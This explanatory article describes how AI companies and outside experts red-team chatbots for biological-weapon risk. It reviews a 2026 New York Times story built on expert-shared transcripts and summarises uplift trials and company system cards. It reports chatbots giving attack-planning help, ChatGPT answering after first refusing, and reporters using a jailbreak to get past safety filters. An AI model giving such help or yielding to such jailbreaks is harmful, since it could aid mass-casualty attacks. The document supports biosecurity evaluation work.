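# The biosecurity testers who showed chatbot transcripts to The New York Times in April 2026, and what the case shows about testing AI models before release

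## Who tests chatbots for biological danger before release, and how?

The companies that build the most capable AI chatbots test new models before release, partly to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Judging that requires biologists, and the companies bring in some from universities, small specialist firms and sometimes government institutes. On 29 April 2026, The New York Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that some of these outside experts had shared with it. How alarming such a conversation is depends a good deal on which version of the model the expert was using and what the company had asked the expert to find out.

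Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully so that its makers can fix it. AI companies engage outside experts or organisations, called contracted testers, to test their models. They usually test a pre-release model, which the public cannot yet use. The public version comes with safeguards: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring, and bans on accounts that break the rules. Because refusals hide what a model knows, companies also make a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. It helps testers estimate uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with other tools, such as a search engine. The company considers the results when it decides whether, when and with which safeguards to release the model. It then describes its tests, the risks and the safeguards in a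 document called a system card.

### Four kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside assessment and sets red teaming apart from them.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to test an early version of the model and reaches its own conclusion about what the model can do. Before GPT-5 launched, for instance, outside groups assessed how well it could plan laboratory work, among other things. OpenAI gave the biology and cybersecurity groups versions of the model with safety measures and versions without them.

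In a methodology review, outsiders assess whether the company's own evidence is sound. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI had tried retraining the model for harm itself, to see how far someone else could get. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its methods and results. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

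OpenAI used expert probing to test GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. It gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and had them work through biological scenarios they had devised themselves, from beginning to end. The specialists then filled in a survey, scoring how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether a motivated beginner would get real step-by-step help or only summaries.

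OpenAI uses the term "red teaming" more narrowly, to mean testing the safeguards. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes teams that try to get past all of the company's defences, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would.

Transcripts from these exercises can look alike but mean different things. A detailed, dangerous answer from a helpful-only model is evidence of capability, but it is no evidence that a member of the public could get the same answer. A refusal from the finished product reveals little about the model's underlying knowledge. The companies also use the terms differently. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses "expert red teaming" for an exercise in which specialists used a helpful-only version and scored its uplift. OpenAI would call that exercise "expert probing."

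### How a campaign runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of how this testing works in practice. It uses "red teaming" more broadly than OpenAI did a year later, so it covers tests of a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards.

A testing campaign starts with choosing people, based on the questions the company wants answered. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, since they have seen the early test results. Ideally, each area of testing has a hypothesis about who might do what to whom. For the natural sciences, the guiding question is whether the model meaningfully changes the risk by making a harmful project faster, cheaper or more accurate, or by reducing the expertise it requires. The outside experts can then expand or refine the initial priorities.

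Next the company decides which version of the model to give the testers. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, each with a drawback.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release, without safeguards | Emerging capabilities, early enough to influence later training | The model is harder to use, is often less capable than the finished one, and lacks its safety behaviour |
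| Pre-release, with some safeguards | How early refusals hold up, and what later training has added | Safety behaviour still differs from the public version |
| Pre-release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | How some of the outer layers, such as filters, perform | Enforcement and detection may still be missing |
| Released product | How the full set of safeguards works for real users | Any finding comes after users already have access |

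Testing a model early leaves the company time to fix problems, but the findings may be out of date if it then releases a different version. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but they come too late for the company to hold anything back.

A helpful-only model avoids part of the problem in the first row. It has had further training meant to make it answer everything, so it should be easier to work with than a raw early version. But Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or sensitive biology tasks, and suspected that some of the model's errors of judgement were more pronounced in that version.

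It is sensible to test several versions of a model, and there are signs that companies now do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. But the time for testing can be short. SecureBio had from 2 to 9 April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off.

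Once the testers have a version, they need instructions. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these may describe the model's known strengths and limits, the safeguards already in place, the most important risk areas and how to record results. Exploratory campaigns let testers choose what to probe, while structured ones set the threat and the format in advance. In a chat interface like ChatGPT's, testers explore the model as ordinary users would. A programming interface allows automated testing in bulk, and a special feedback platform can show several answers to one question side by side.

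The tester's last step is to document the results. A typical entry includes the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of problem, a risk rating and notes explaining the rating. Without those notes, someone reading the transcript can see that an answer looks frightening or harmless, but can't tell whether a specialist thought it was correct, new or useful. OpenAI's staff then review the results against company policy and turn some of them into automated tests for later models.

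### From GPT-4 to the present

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 in 2022 set the pattern for later testing. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, for the Financial Times, that about 50 academics and other experts tested the model over six months. The group included lawyers, teachers and a startup founder, Nathan Labenz, and tested for bias, falsehood and help with crime as well as biological and chemical risks. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, got the model to help with a chemical weapons problem, which OpenAI addressed before launch. Each expert worked 10 to 40 hours, and most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour, or about $1,000 to $4,000 in total.

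White's test showed that the model could produce something dangerous, but not how much the model added, because nobody attempted the same task without it. RAND, an American research organisation, made that comparison in its own exercise (RAND, 2024). Teams of researchers role-played attackers planning a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and others to use the internet alone, and a panel of experts scored the plans.

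By 2024 companies were testing their models more continuously. One GPT-4o tester, quoted anonymously in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, worked through five or six pre-release versions in three months. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology early access to their models.

In 2025 the tests began to change how companies released their models. Anthropic ran a controlled trial, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. After trials of this kind, expert red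 teaming and a series of automated tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. It said in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it lacked definitive evidence of danger but would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

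### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI still applies the High label, which covers meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, exceeded OpenAI's provisional thresholds on three of four tests at that level. It stayed below the thresholds for "Critical", a level that includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. The Critical thresholds are partly a matter of opinion, since OpenAI set three of them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and said that choosing a number was difficult.

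SecureBio's evaluation of Astra covered biological knowledge, longer tasks the model carried out by itself, refusals, and manual testing. Refusals can be the weak point. SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts. The best performers refuse more than 90% by combining the model's own training with safeguards around it.

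Outside biologists now contribute to testing in ways that don't involve talking to a chatbot. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November card on one test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model has to predict what each experiment will support. Another outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

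Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and outside evaluators ran others. In the expert exercise, specialists scored the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The results of such a small panel can depend on who is on it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that most of Anthropic's case for placing the model below its upper threshold depends on shortcomings that people found in such exercises.

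Anthropic also commissioned a defensive exercise from an outside firm, Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Similar work for Mythos 5.2, released in November, involved more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new card, in which 13 of 16 participants in a biology scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model stayed below the upper threshold, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have crossed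 it.

There is less evidence about how Google's models are tested. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial by Anthropic but none by Google DeepMind or the other companies it covered. That list covers only one testing method and is dated, since OpenAI now cites uplift studies involving practical laboratory work. It therefore doesn't show who tests Google's models today.

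### Pay, and the shortage of testers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Under that policy, assessors don't lose pay for reporting problems, but OpenAI still chooses whom to hire next time. Leonard Tang, who runs the testing firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that models need a tester free of any conflict of interest. OpenAI was paying his firm for its work on GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer.

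Government institutes do not have that problem, but their role in biological testing is less visible. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's card describes the institute's findings on whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. SecureBio did the outside biological evaluation described in the same card.

Suitable testers are scarce because few people know both enough biology to recognise a correct and dangerous answer and enough about chatbots to draw one out. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that testers would need to know more biology as models improved, because more sophisticated answers take more knowledge to judge. Scores on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test support this warning. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%, excluding the questions it refused to answer.

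A model's test score does not show that its judgement is sound, however, and experts still catch errors that others miss. Anthropic's reviewers found scaling errors and guessed figures in Mythos 5.1's plans. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to spot such mistakes, while others carried them forward. The companies therefore need specialists as much as before, and have to find them among people with other jobs or at organisations that are still growing. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025.

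## What did the experts show The New York Times, and what did they hold back?

*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance's Times article of 29 April, centers on three scientists: David Relman of Stanford University, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a scientist in the American Midwest who asked not to be named. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, carried the full syndicated text as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Relman described a confidential test of a chatbot that the public could not yet use. Esvelt and the Midwestern scientist shared conversations with publicly available chatbots. Many later accounts left out this difference, although it determines how much the article reveals about testing before release.

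### Relman's confidential test

An AI company had hired Relman, a microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, he was working at home when the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen harder to treat. It then produced a plan for releasing the pathogen in a public place, including a gap in security there and ways to cause more deaths and avoid capture. Relman told the Times that the chatbot was answering questions he had not thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. He was so shaken that he went for a walk.

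Relman would not identify the chatbot or its maker, citing a confidentiality agreement with the company. He apparently told the newspaper more about the biology, since he asked it to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics in case they inspired an attack. Unlike those omissions, which protect the public, withholding the company's name mainly protects the company.

The article contains none of the chatbot's words from that evening, and Dance does not report seeing a transcript. Relman is a well-qualified witness, but readers cannot check how accurate the instructions were or whether he was using a helpful-only model. Relman said the company added some safeguards after his testing, but he felt they were insufficient.

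### Esvelt's conversations, and the virus protocol

Esvelt is a genetic engineer who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He has warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology, including in a demonstration for a 2023 White House meeting, and Dance calls him "something of a Cassandra" in his field. He gave the Times transcripts of conversations with three companies' chatbots. In one, ChatGPT discussed how to spread biological material over an American city. Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the economic damage they could do and, in a separate chat, advised on getting a biological weapon past security checks. Anthropic's Claude supplied a recipe for a new toxin for use on rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily.

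He held back other conversations because he considered them too dangerous to share. Esvelt and other scientists told the Times they worry about giving attackers a guide, but hope publicity will push the companies to improve their safeguards. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt said. He wants the companies to withhold much more biological information from ordinary users and give it only to people they approve.

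Esvelt's consulting work does not mean these conversations were contracted tests. Dance reports that Esvelt has kept probing the leading chatbots since 2023 and does not mention an assignment for any of the chats. Some of them were with Gemini, and Dance does not list Google among the companies Esvelt has consulted for.

The Midwestern scientist used Deep Research, a Google tool that compiles long written reports. He asked it for a step-by-step protocol for making a dangerous virus and received 8,000 words. He told the Times that the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm. Dance reports no contract between him and any AI company. The scientist asked not to be named because he feared professional reprisal. Relman is named, but readers don't know which product he used.

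| Person | Tie to an AI company | Model | What the Times received | What stayed out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Relman | One company, unnamed, hired him to test its chatbot | Pre-release | His description of a session; no transcript reported | Company and product: confidentiality agreement. Pathogen and other specifics: fear of inspiring an attack |
| Kevin Esvelt | Has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI; no contract reported for these chats | Public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Conversations about spreading material over a city, threats to livestock, evading security and a new toxin | Other conversations: he thought them too dangerous to share |
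| Scientist in the Midwest | None reported | Public (Google's Deep Research) | A long protocol for making a virus | His name: fear of professional reprisal |

The Times also ran its own tests. Reporters used a well-known jailbreaking method, a way of prompting a chatbot to get past its safety filters, and ChatGPT then discussed details of a lethal virus. Esvelt had said that Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. The reporters checked and found that not every version of Claude still available refused.

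The experts shared more than a dozen conversations, but Dance describes only about five in any detail. Readers can't tell from the article whether the rest were better or worse.

### The mistaken story of leaked tests

Within days, some accounts wrongly reported that testers had leaked their tests. Mugglehead's *Yet another scare* (2026), from a Canadian investment magazine, claimed that Relman and others had handed over transcripts of safety tests they had done for AI companies. It also attributed what Relman saw to public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although he had described an unreleased product and refused to name its maker. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* is an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It wrongly attributes the conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude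 to security experts hired by AI companies. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

A specialist newsletter on AI and biology, *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026), also gave the impression that the transcripts came from red-teaming work. It described the sources as scientists who red-team leading chatbots and had shared transcripts with the Times. Some of them do red-team chatbots, but the transcripts did not come from that work. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) was more accurate. It made clear that the chatbots were already on the market and told Relman's story separately, but it didn't mention that his chatbot was still unreleased.

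Dance does not identify any of the conversations as a record of a confidential test, and the ones he describes in detail involved publicly available products. Readers could easily mistake the conversations for the vetting because he introduces Relman as one of a small group of experts whom AI companies enlist to vet their products, then immediately reports that some of these experts have shared conversations showing what "even publicly available models" can do. The word "even" also leaves open the possibility that a few of the chats he doesn't describe involved models that were not public.

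The mistake matters because a tester who leaked a confidential transcript might have broken a contract, while any customer could show a reporter a chat with a public product. It also makes the article look like strong evidence about testing before release, when its best-documented material concerns products already on sale. Those chats show what a determined expert could get from a chatbot with its public safeguards in place. In the article, only Relman's account addresses whether contracted testers had found the same problems before launch, or whether a company had heard about them and gone ahead anyway.

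Some coverage also exaggerated the content. Futurism's *Bug Tester* reported that a model had given Relman "viable instructions" for engineering and weaponising a pathogen. Relman found the exchange alarming, but Dance does not report that anyone established whether the instructions would work.

### How the newspaper checked the transcripts

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. According to the full text in The Star, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggested ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic." Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He said experienced attackers may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it.

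Both men were talking mainly about planning and delivery, where a chatbot can be useful even if it gets some laboratory details wrong. Neither comment supports the idea that a beginner could follow a transcript from start to finish. Other experts pointed to published studies of what chatbots know and whom they help. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus and compared it to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He too was concerned about experienced people using AI. Dance does not say whether Palacios was one of the seven.

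The article quotes only Hanke and Kuhn on the conversations themselves, so it is hard to know how far the seven agreed. It gives no scores and no count of how many reviewers thought the answers accurate, new or dangerous, and it does not report that anyone tried to find the same information with a search engine. The newspaper's check was more modest than a company's testing campaign. It established that at least some well-qualified people who had not produced the transcripts found parts of them realistic and potentially useful to an attacker. Dance does not report showing the reviewers anything from Relman's session, so the check does not cover Relman's account.

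Dance also described the arrest of a physician in the Indian state of Gujarat, whom police accused of plotting an attack with a toxin for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches that use AI. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, the information he wanted was already online, while Google said it did not know enough to comment. The OECD's monitor cites the arrest as one reason for classing the whole story as an "incident" rather than a hazard. But the case came from the police and is not evidence about the experts' transcripts.

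### What the companies replied

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the Times that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. They also responded to individual examples.

| Conversation | Reply |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on spreading material over a city | OpenAI: the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm" |
| ChatGPT, on a lethal virus, after jail-breaking by the Times | OpenAI: it regularly monitors for such weaknesses |
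| Gemini, on livestock and on evading security | Google: its biologists found the information publicly available and not harmful, and the chats came from an earlier model |
| Google's Deep Research, on making a virus | Google: its newest models would no longer answer this or other "more serious" requests |
| Claude, on a new toxin | Anthropic: there is a great difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act |
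| Claude, on a threat to agriculture, with different results from different versions | Anthropic: the difference is intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information |
| Relman's unnamed chatbot | None: he did not identify the company |

In the first example, ChatGPT first refused, saying the information would be "too easy to repurpose for harm." It then modelled how a harmless material would spread over a large city. OpenAI may well be right that the result was no use to an attacker, but the safeguard still failed by ChatGPT's own standard, and OpenAI's reply doesn't address that failure.

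Google's replies are consistent, since a company can block a request as a precaution without believing that the earlier answer was dangerous. But by calling some of the requests "more serious," Google conceded that it would rather its models did not answer them. Dance also cited a new report that ranked Google's latest model below other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts.

Esvelt and Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, had a real scientific disagreement over Claude's toxin recipe. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people with relatively little trouble. Sanderford thought the model had produced convincing text that gave people little they could act on. She acknowledged that AI poses risks, and said Anthropic sets its filters strictly enough to block some harmless biology questions too. An outsider would need to read the recipe to judge who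 is right, and there are good reasons not to print it. Her explanation of the older models is harder to accept as it stands. It depends on those models knowing less, yet one gave the Times a detailed answer about the conditions in which the pathogen would do the most damage to a crop.

Relman's story is the most frightening in the article and the only one about an unreleased product. Because of his confidentiality agreement, the Times could not ask the product's maker to respond, or ask which version he had used and what the company changed afterwards. The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, a claim that OpenAI denies.

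### Official reactions

The only official reply to the article appears in the article itself, where a White House official responded to Dance's reporting that several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025 without being replaced, and that federal budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half. The official said the administration was committed to keeping Americans safe and still had staff working on biodefence. Since then, there has been no public sign of a hearing, an inquiry or a new rule prompted by the article, and no company is known to have come forward as the one that hired Relman.

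Some events around that time only look like responses to the Times article. Mugglehead presents a new Australian office for AI and biosecurity as part of a swift reaction by governments, but also notes that Australia set it up before the article appeared. In May, President Trump dropped what would have been his administration's first executive order on AI safety, reportedly hours before he was due to sign it. *Five Things*, in the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), covered the reversal, but nothing known connects the draft order or Trump's decision to drop it to the Times article.

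### The letter on DNA orders

On 4 June, five weeks after the article, Relman, Esvelt and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to American legislators. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress. The foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the full text. A US commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2026), counted 69 signatories that week, and more have signed since.

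The signatories want Congress to regulate companies that make DNA and RNA to order. Many of these companies already check orders voluntarily. Under a mandatory system, all of them would have to look for sequences of concern and verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping. They would also have to keep records so investigators could trace a dangerous order that got through. Companies that sell the machines for making DNA would have similar duties.

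The letter does not mention the Times article. Its signatories call the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed," but warn that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. That helps explain how the chief executives could sign beside Esvelt, whose transcripts their companies had just dismissed, and beside Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. It also limits what the letter shows about the companies, which asked for a legal duty on another industry. The letter does not address how they should test their own models or respond to a tester's warning.

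The campaign for screening was already under way before Dance's article. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a screening bill in February, more than two months earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions the Times's findings as background to the letter, but this is the journalist's link. Neither the organisers nor the signatories are on record as saying that the article prompted them.

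In Askhoma's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*, Relman says that because screening may sometimes fail, there must be other points of control. "That's where the AI companies are going to have to step up," he adds. He had reason for concern, since Microsoft researchers had shown that AI design tools could produce potentially dangerous sequences that screening software missed. His remark is the closest he has come to a public follow-up on the companies' responsibilities, and it includes no further details about his test.

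Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited the letter on 24 June when he wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A presidential order of May 2025 had given that office 90 days to revise or replace the government's screening framework. More than 400 days later, Ossoff wrote, it was unclear whether the office had done so. He also asked whether Kratsios thought the use of AI in biology needed regulation, and requested answers by 17 July. He did not mention the Times or the testers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has since written that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science, but that Congress has yet to extend screening to everyone else.

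### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July The Wall Street Journal published an investigation that included evidence about ordinary users, which the Times article largely lacked. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate," according to people familiar with the matter. Pearl notes that the Journal did not fully explain how the questions came to light but strongly implied that they came from real users, not testing exercises.

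OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and no law required it to. It told the Journal that it refers such requests to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. According to the Journal's reporting, as summarized in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding problematic answers after the release, and OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

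OpenAI's public statement at launch was more guarded. In its system card, *GPT-5*, the company gave the reasoning version of the model the same precautionary "High" rating as ChatGPT Agent, again saying that it lacked definitive evidence of danger. The two accounts agree that OpenAI applied a high rating that summer but differ on how strong its evidence was. The card was published before the company changed its mind in the autumn, so it doesn't explain that change.

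The two newspapers' findings are consistent but cover different things. Esvelt showed what an expert could get from public chatbots, and the Journal reported that people with unknown motives had been asking one of them for similar things. Neither finding can confirm Relman's account, which concerns a product that no member of the public had used.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which lawmakers had already introduced in June, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Depending on the bill's final wording, developers might have to report a finding like Relman's even if the tester could not speak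 about it.

In September Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off scientists whose work with its models could have contributed to weapons, though it could not tell whether their research was legitimate, Volz reported for the Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases and quoted Tom Inglesby, who directs the centre at Johns Hopkins where Hanke works. Inglesby credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out that both steps were voluntary. He said no US government policy requires anyone to assess the most advanced models for biological risks on a national security scale.

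## Did the transcripts show a real danger?

Nobody disputes that the chatbots wrote the answers in the transcripts, but the companies and the experts disagree about how much those answers would help someone who wanted to hurt people. That depends a good deal on the person's expertise, since a first-year student and a trained virologist could learn very different things from the same conversation.

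### The two arguments

The companies made several claims in their replies to the Times, and each has to be checked differently. Anyone with the transcripts could search for the information to see whether it was already public, in which case a search engine would have served an attacker just as well. A specialist could judge whether the chats lacked necessary detail. Only laboratory work could fully settle Sanderford's point that plausible text may be of little practical use.

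Sceptics quoted in the full text in The Star share the companies' view. They argue that chatbots present information already on the internet, and that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on expertise. Some scientists in the article think the benefits of AI easily outweigh any small added risk.

The experts reply that finding a fact is often the easy part. An attacker also has to work out which published methods matter, how they fit together and what is likely to go wrong, and a chatbot will do that on request. Gemini's ranking of threats to livestock by economic damage was a piece of planning, even though every fact in it may have been public. Relman said his chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask, which a search engine rarely does. This kind of help is most useful to people who already have the training to use it.

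Most experts still think a major biological attack is unlikely, according to The Star, which reports a few dozen fairly small attacks around the world since 1970. But dozens of experts told the Times that AI is among several technologies that have meaningfully raised the risk by increasing the number of people who could cause harm. Because a major attack is unlikely but an effective weapon could kill millions, two people could agree about everything in a transcript and still disagree about whether the company should have allowed the chatbot to give those answers.

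### Why a transcript cannot measure uplift

Measuring uplift means comparing what someone got from the model with what the same person would have found in the same time with a search engine and a textbook. A transcript shows only the first, and it ends before anyone tries to carry out the plan.

How much a chatbot helps also depends on the user's expertise. Esvelt knows which follow-up questions to ask and is likely to notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may do neither. He also chose which conversations to share, after years of probing chatbots, so the selection can't show how often they give answers like these. Transcripts are useful for showing that a safeguard failed and for letting a specialist check whether an answer was accurate, but they don't measure uplift.

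A better test would give people with similar training the same task and access to the internet, and give a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot as well. Judges would score the results without knowing who had used the chatbot. Testing the experts' main claim would require trained biologists and a task that involves planning, while participants would have to go on to laboratory work to test Sanderford's claim. Researchers can't ethically let participants make a weapon, so every study uses a harmless substitute, and people can always argue about how good the substitute is.

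### What the models know

The Times cited one result that had "shocked the field": ChatGPT had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. The figure comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions focus on troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for good or harm, but left out overtly hazardous material.

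For each question, test-takers have to pick out all the true statements from a set. This strict scoring helps explain why the virologists averaged only about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague. The model still beat most of them, even within their own specialities.

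The 94% figure is out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher.

These scores weaken the suggestion that chatbots merely produce convincing text, since they answer this kind of question correctly more often than specialists do. But the test questions supply the relevant details. Someone working alone has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, describe the problem properly and carry out the advice. Mueller and Donoughe, writing for the organisation that built the test, say that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk is an open question.

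### Novices in a laboratory

Dance also mentions an unnamed study, backed by AI companies, which found that chatbots can help novices learn some laboratory skills but are not particularly helpful across the complex work of making a virus. His description fits the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

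The trial involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus, using a harmless substitute. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

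Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

This result is the best evidence for the companies' side of the argument, but it is weaker than it looks because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

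When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, however, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one basic task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit.

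Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The AI users trusted their chatbots less as the weeks went by, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. The models date from the summer of 2025, when Relman was testing his chatbot. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do, and that warning applies more strongly at the end of 2026 than when they wrote it.

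### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when the tasks involve no lab work. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices biology problems they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, did longer technical tasks either with AI or without it, and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

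Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the fourth, general molecular biology, the experts led by about seven percentage points.

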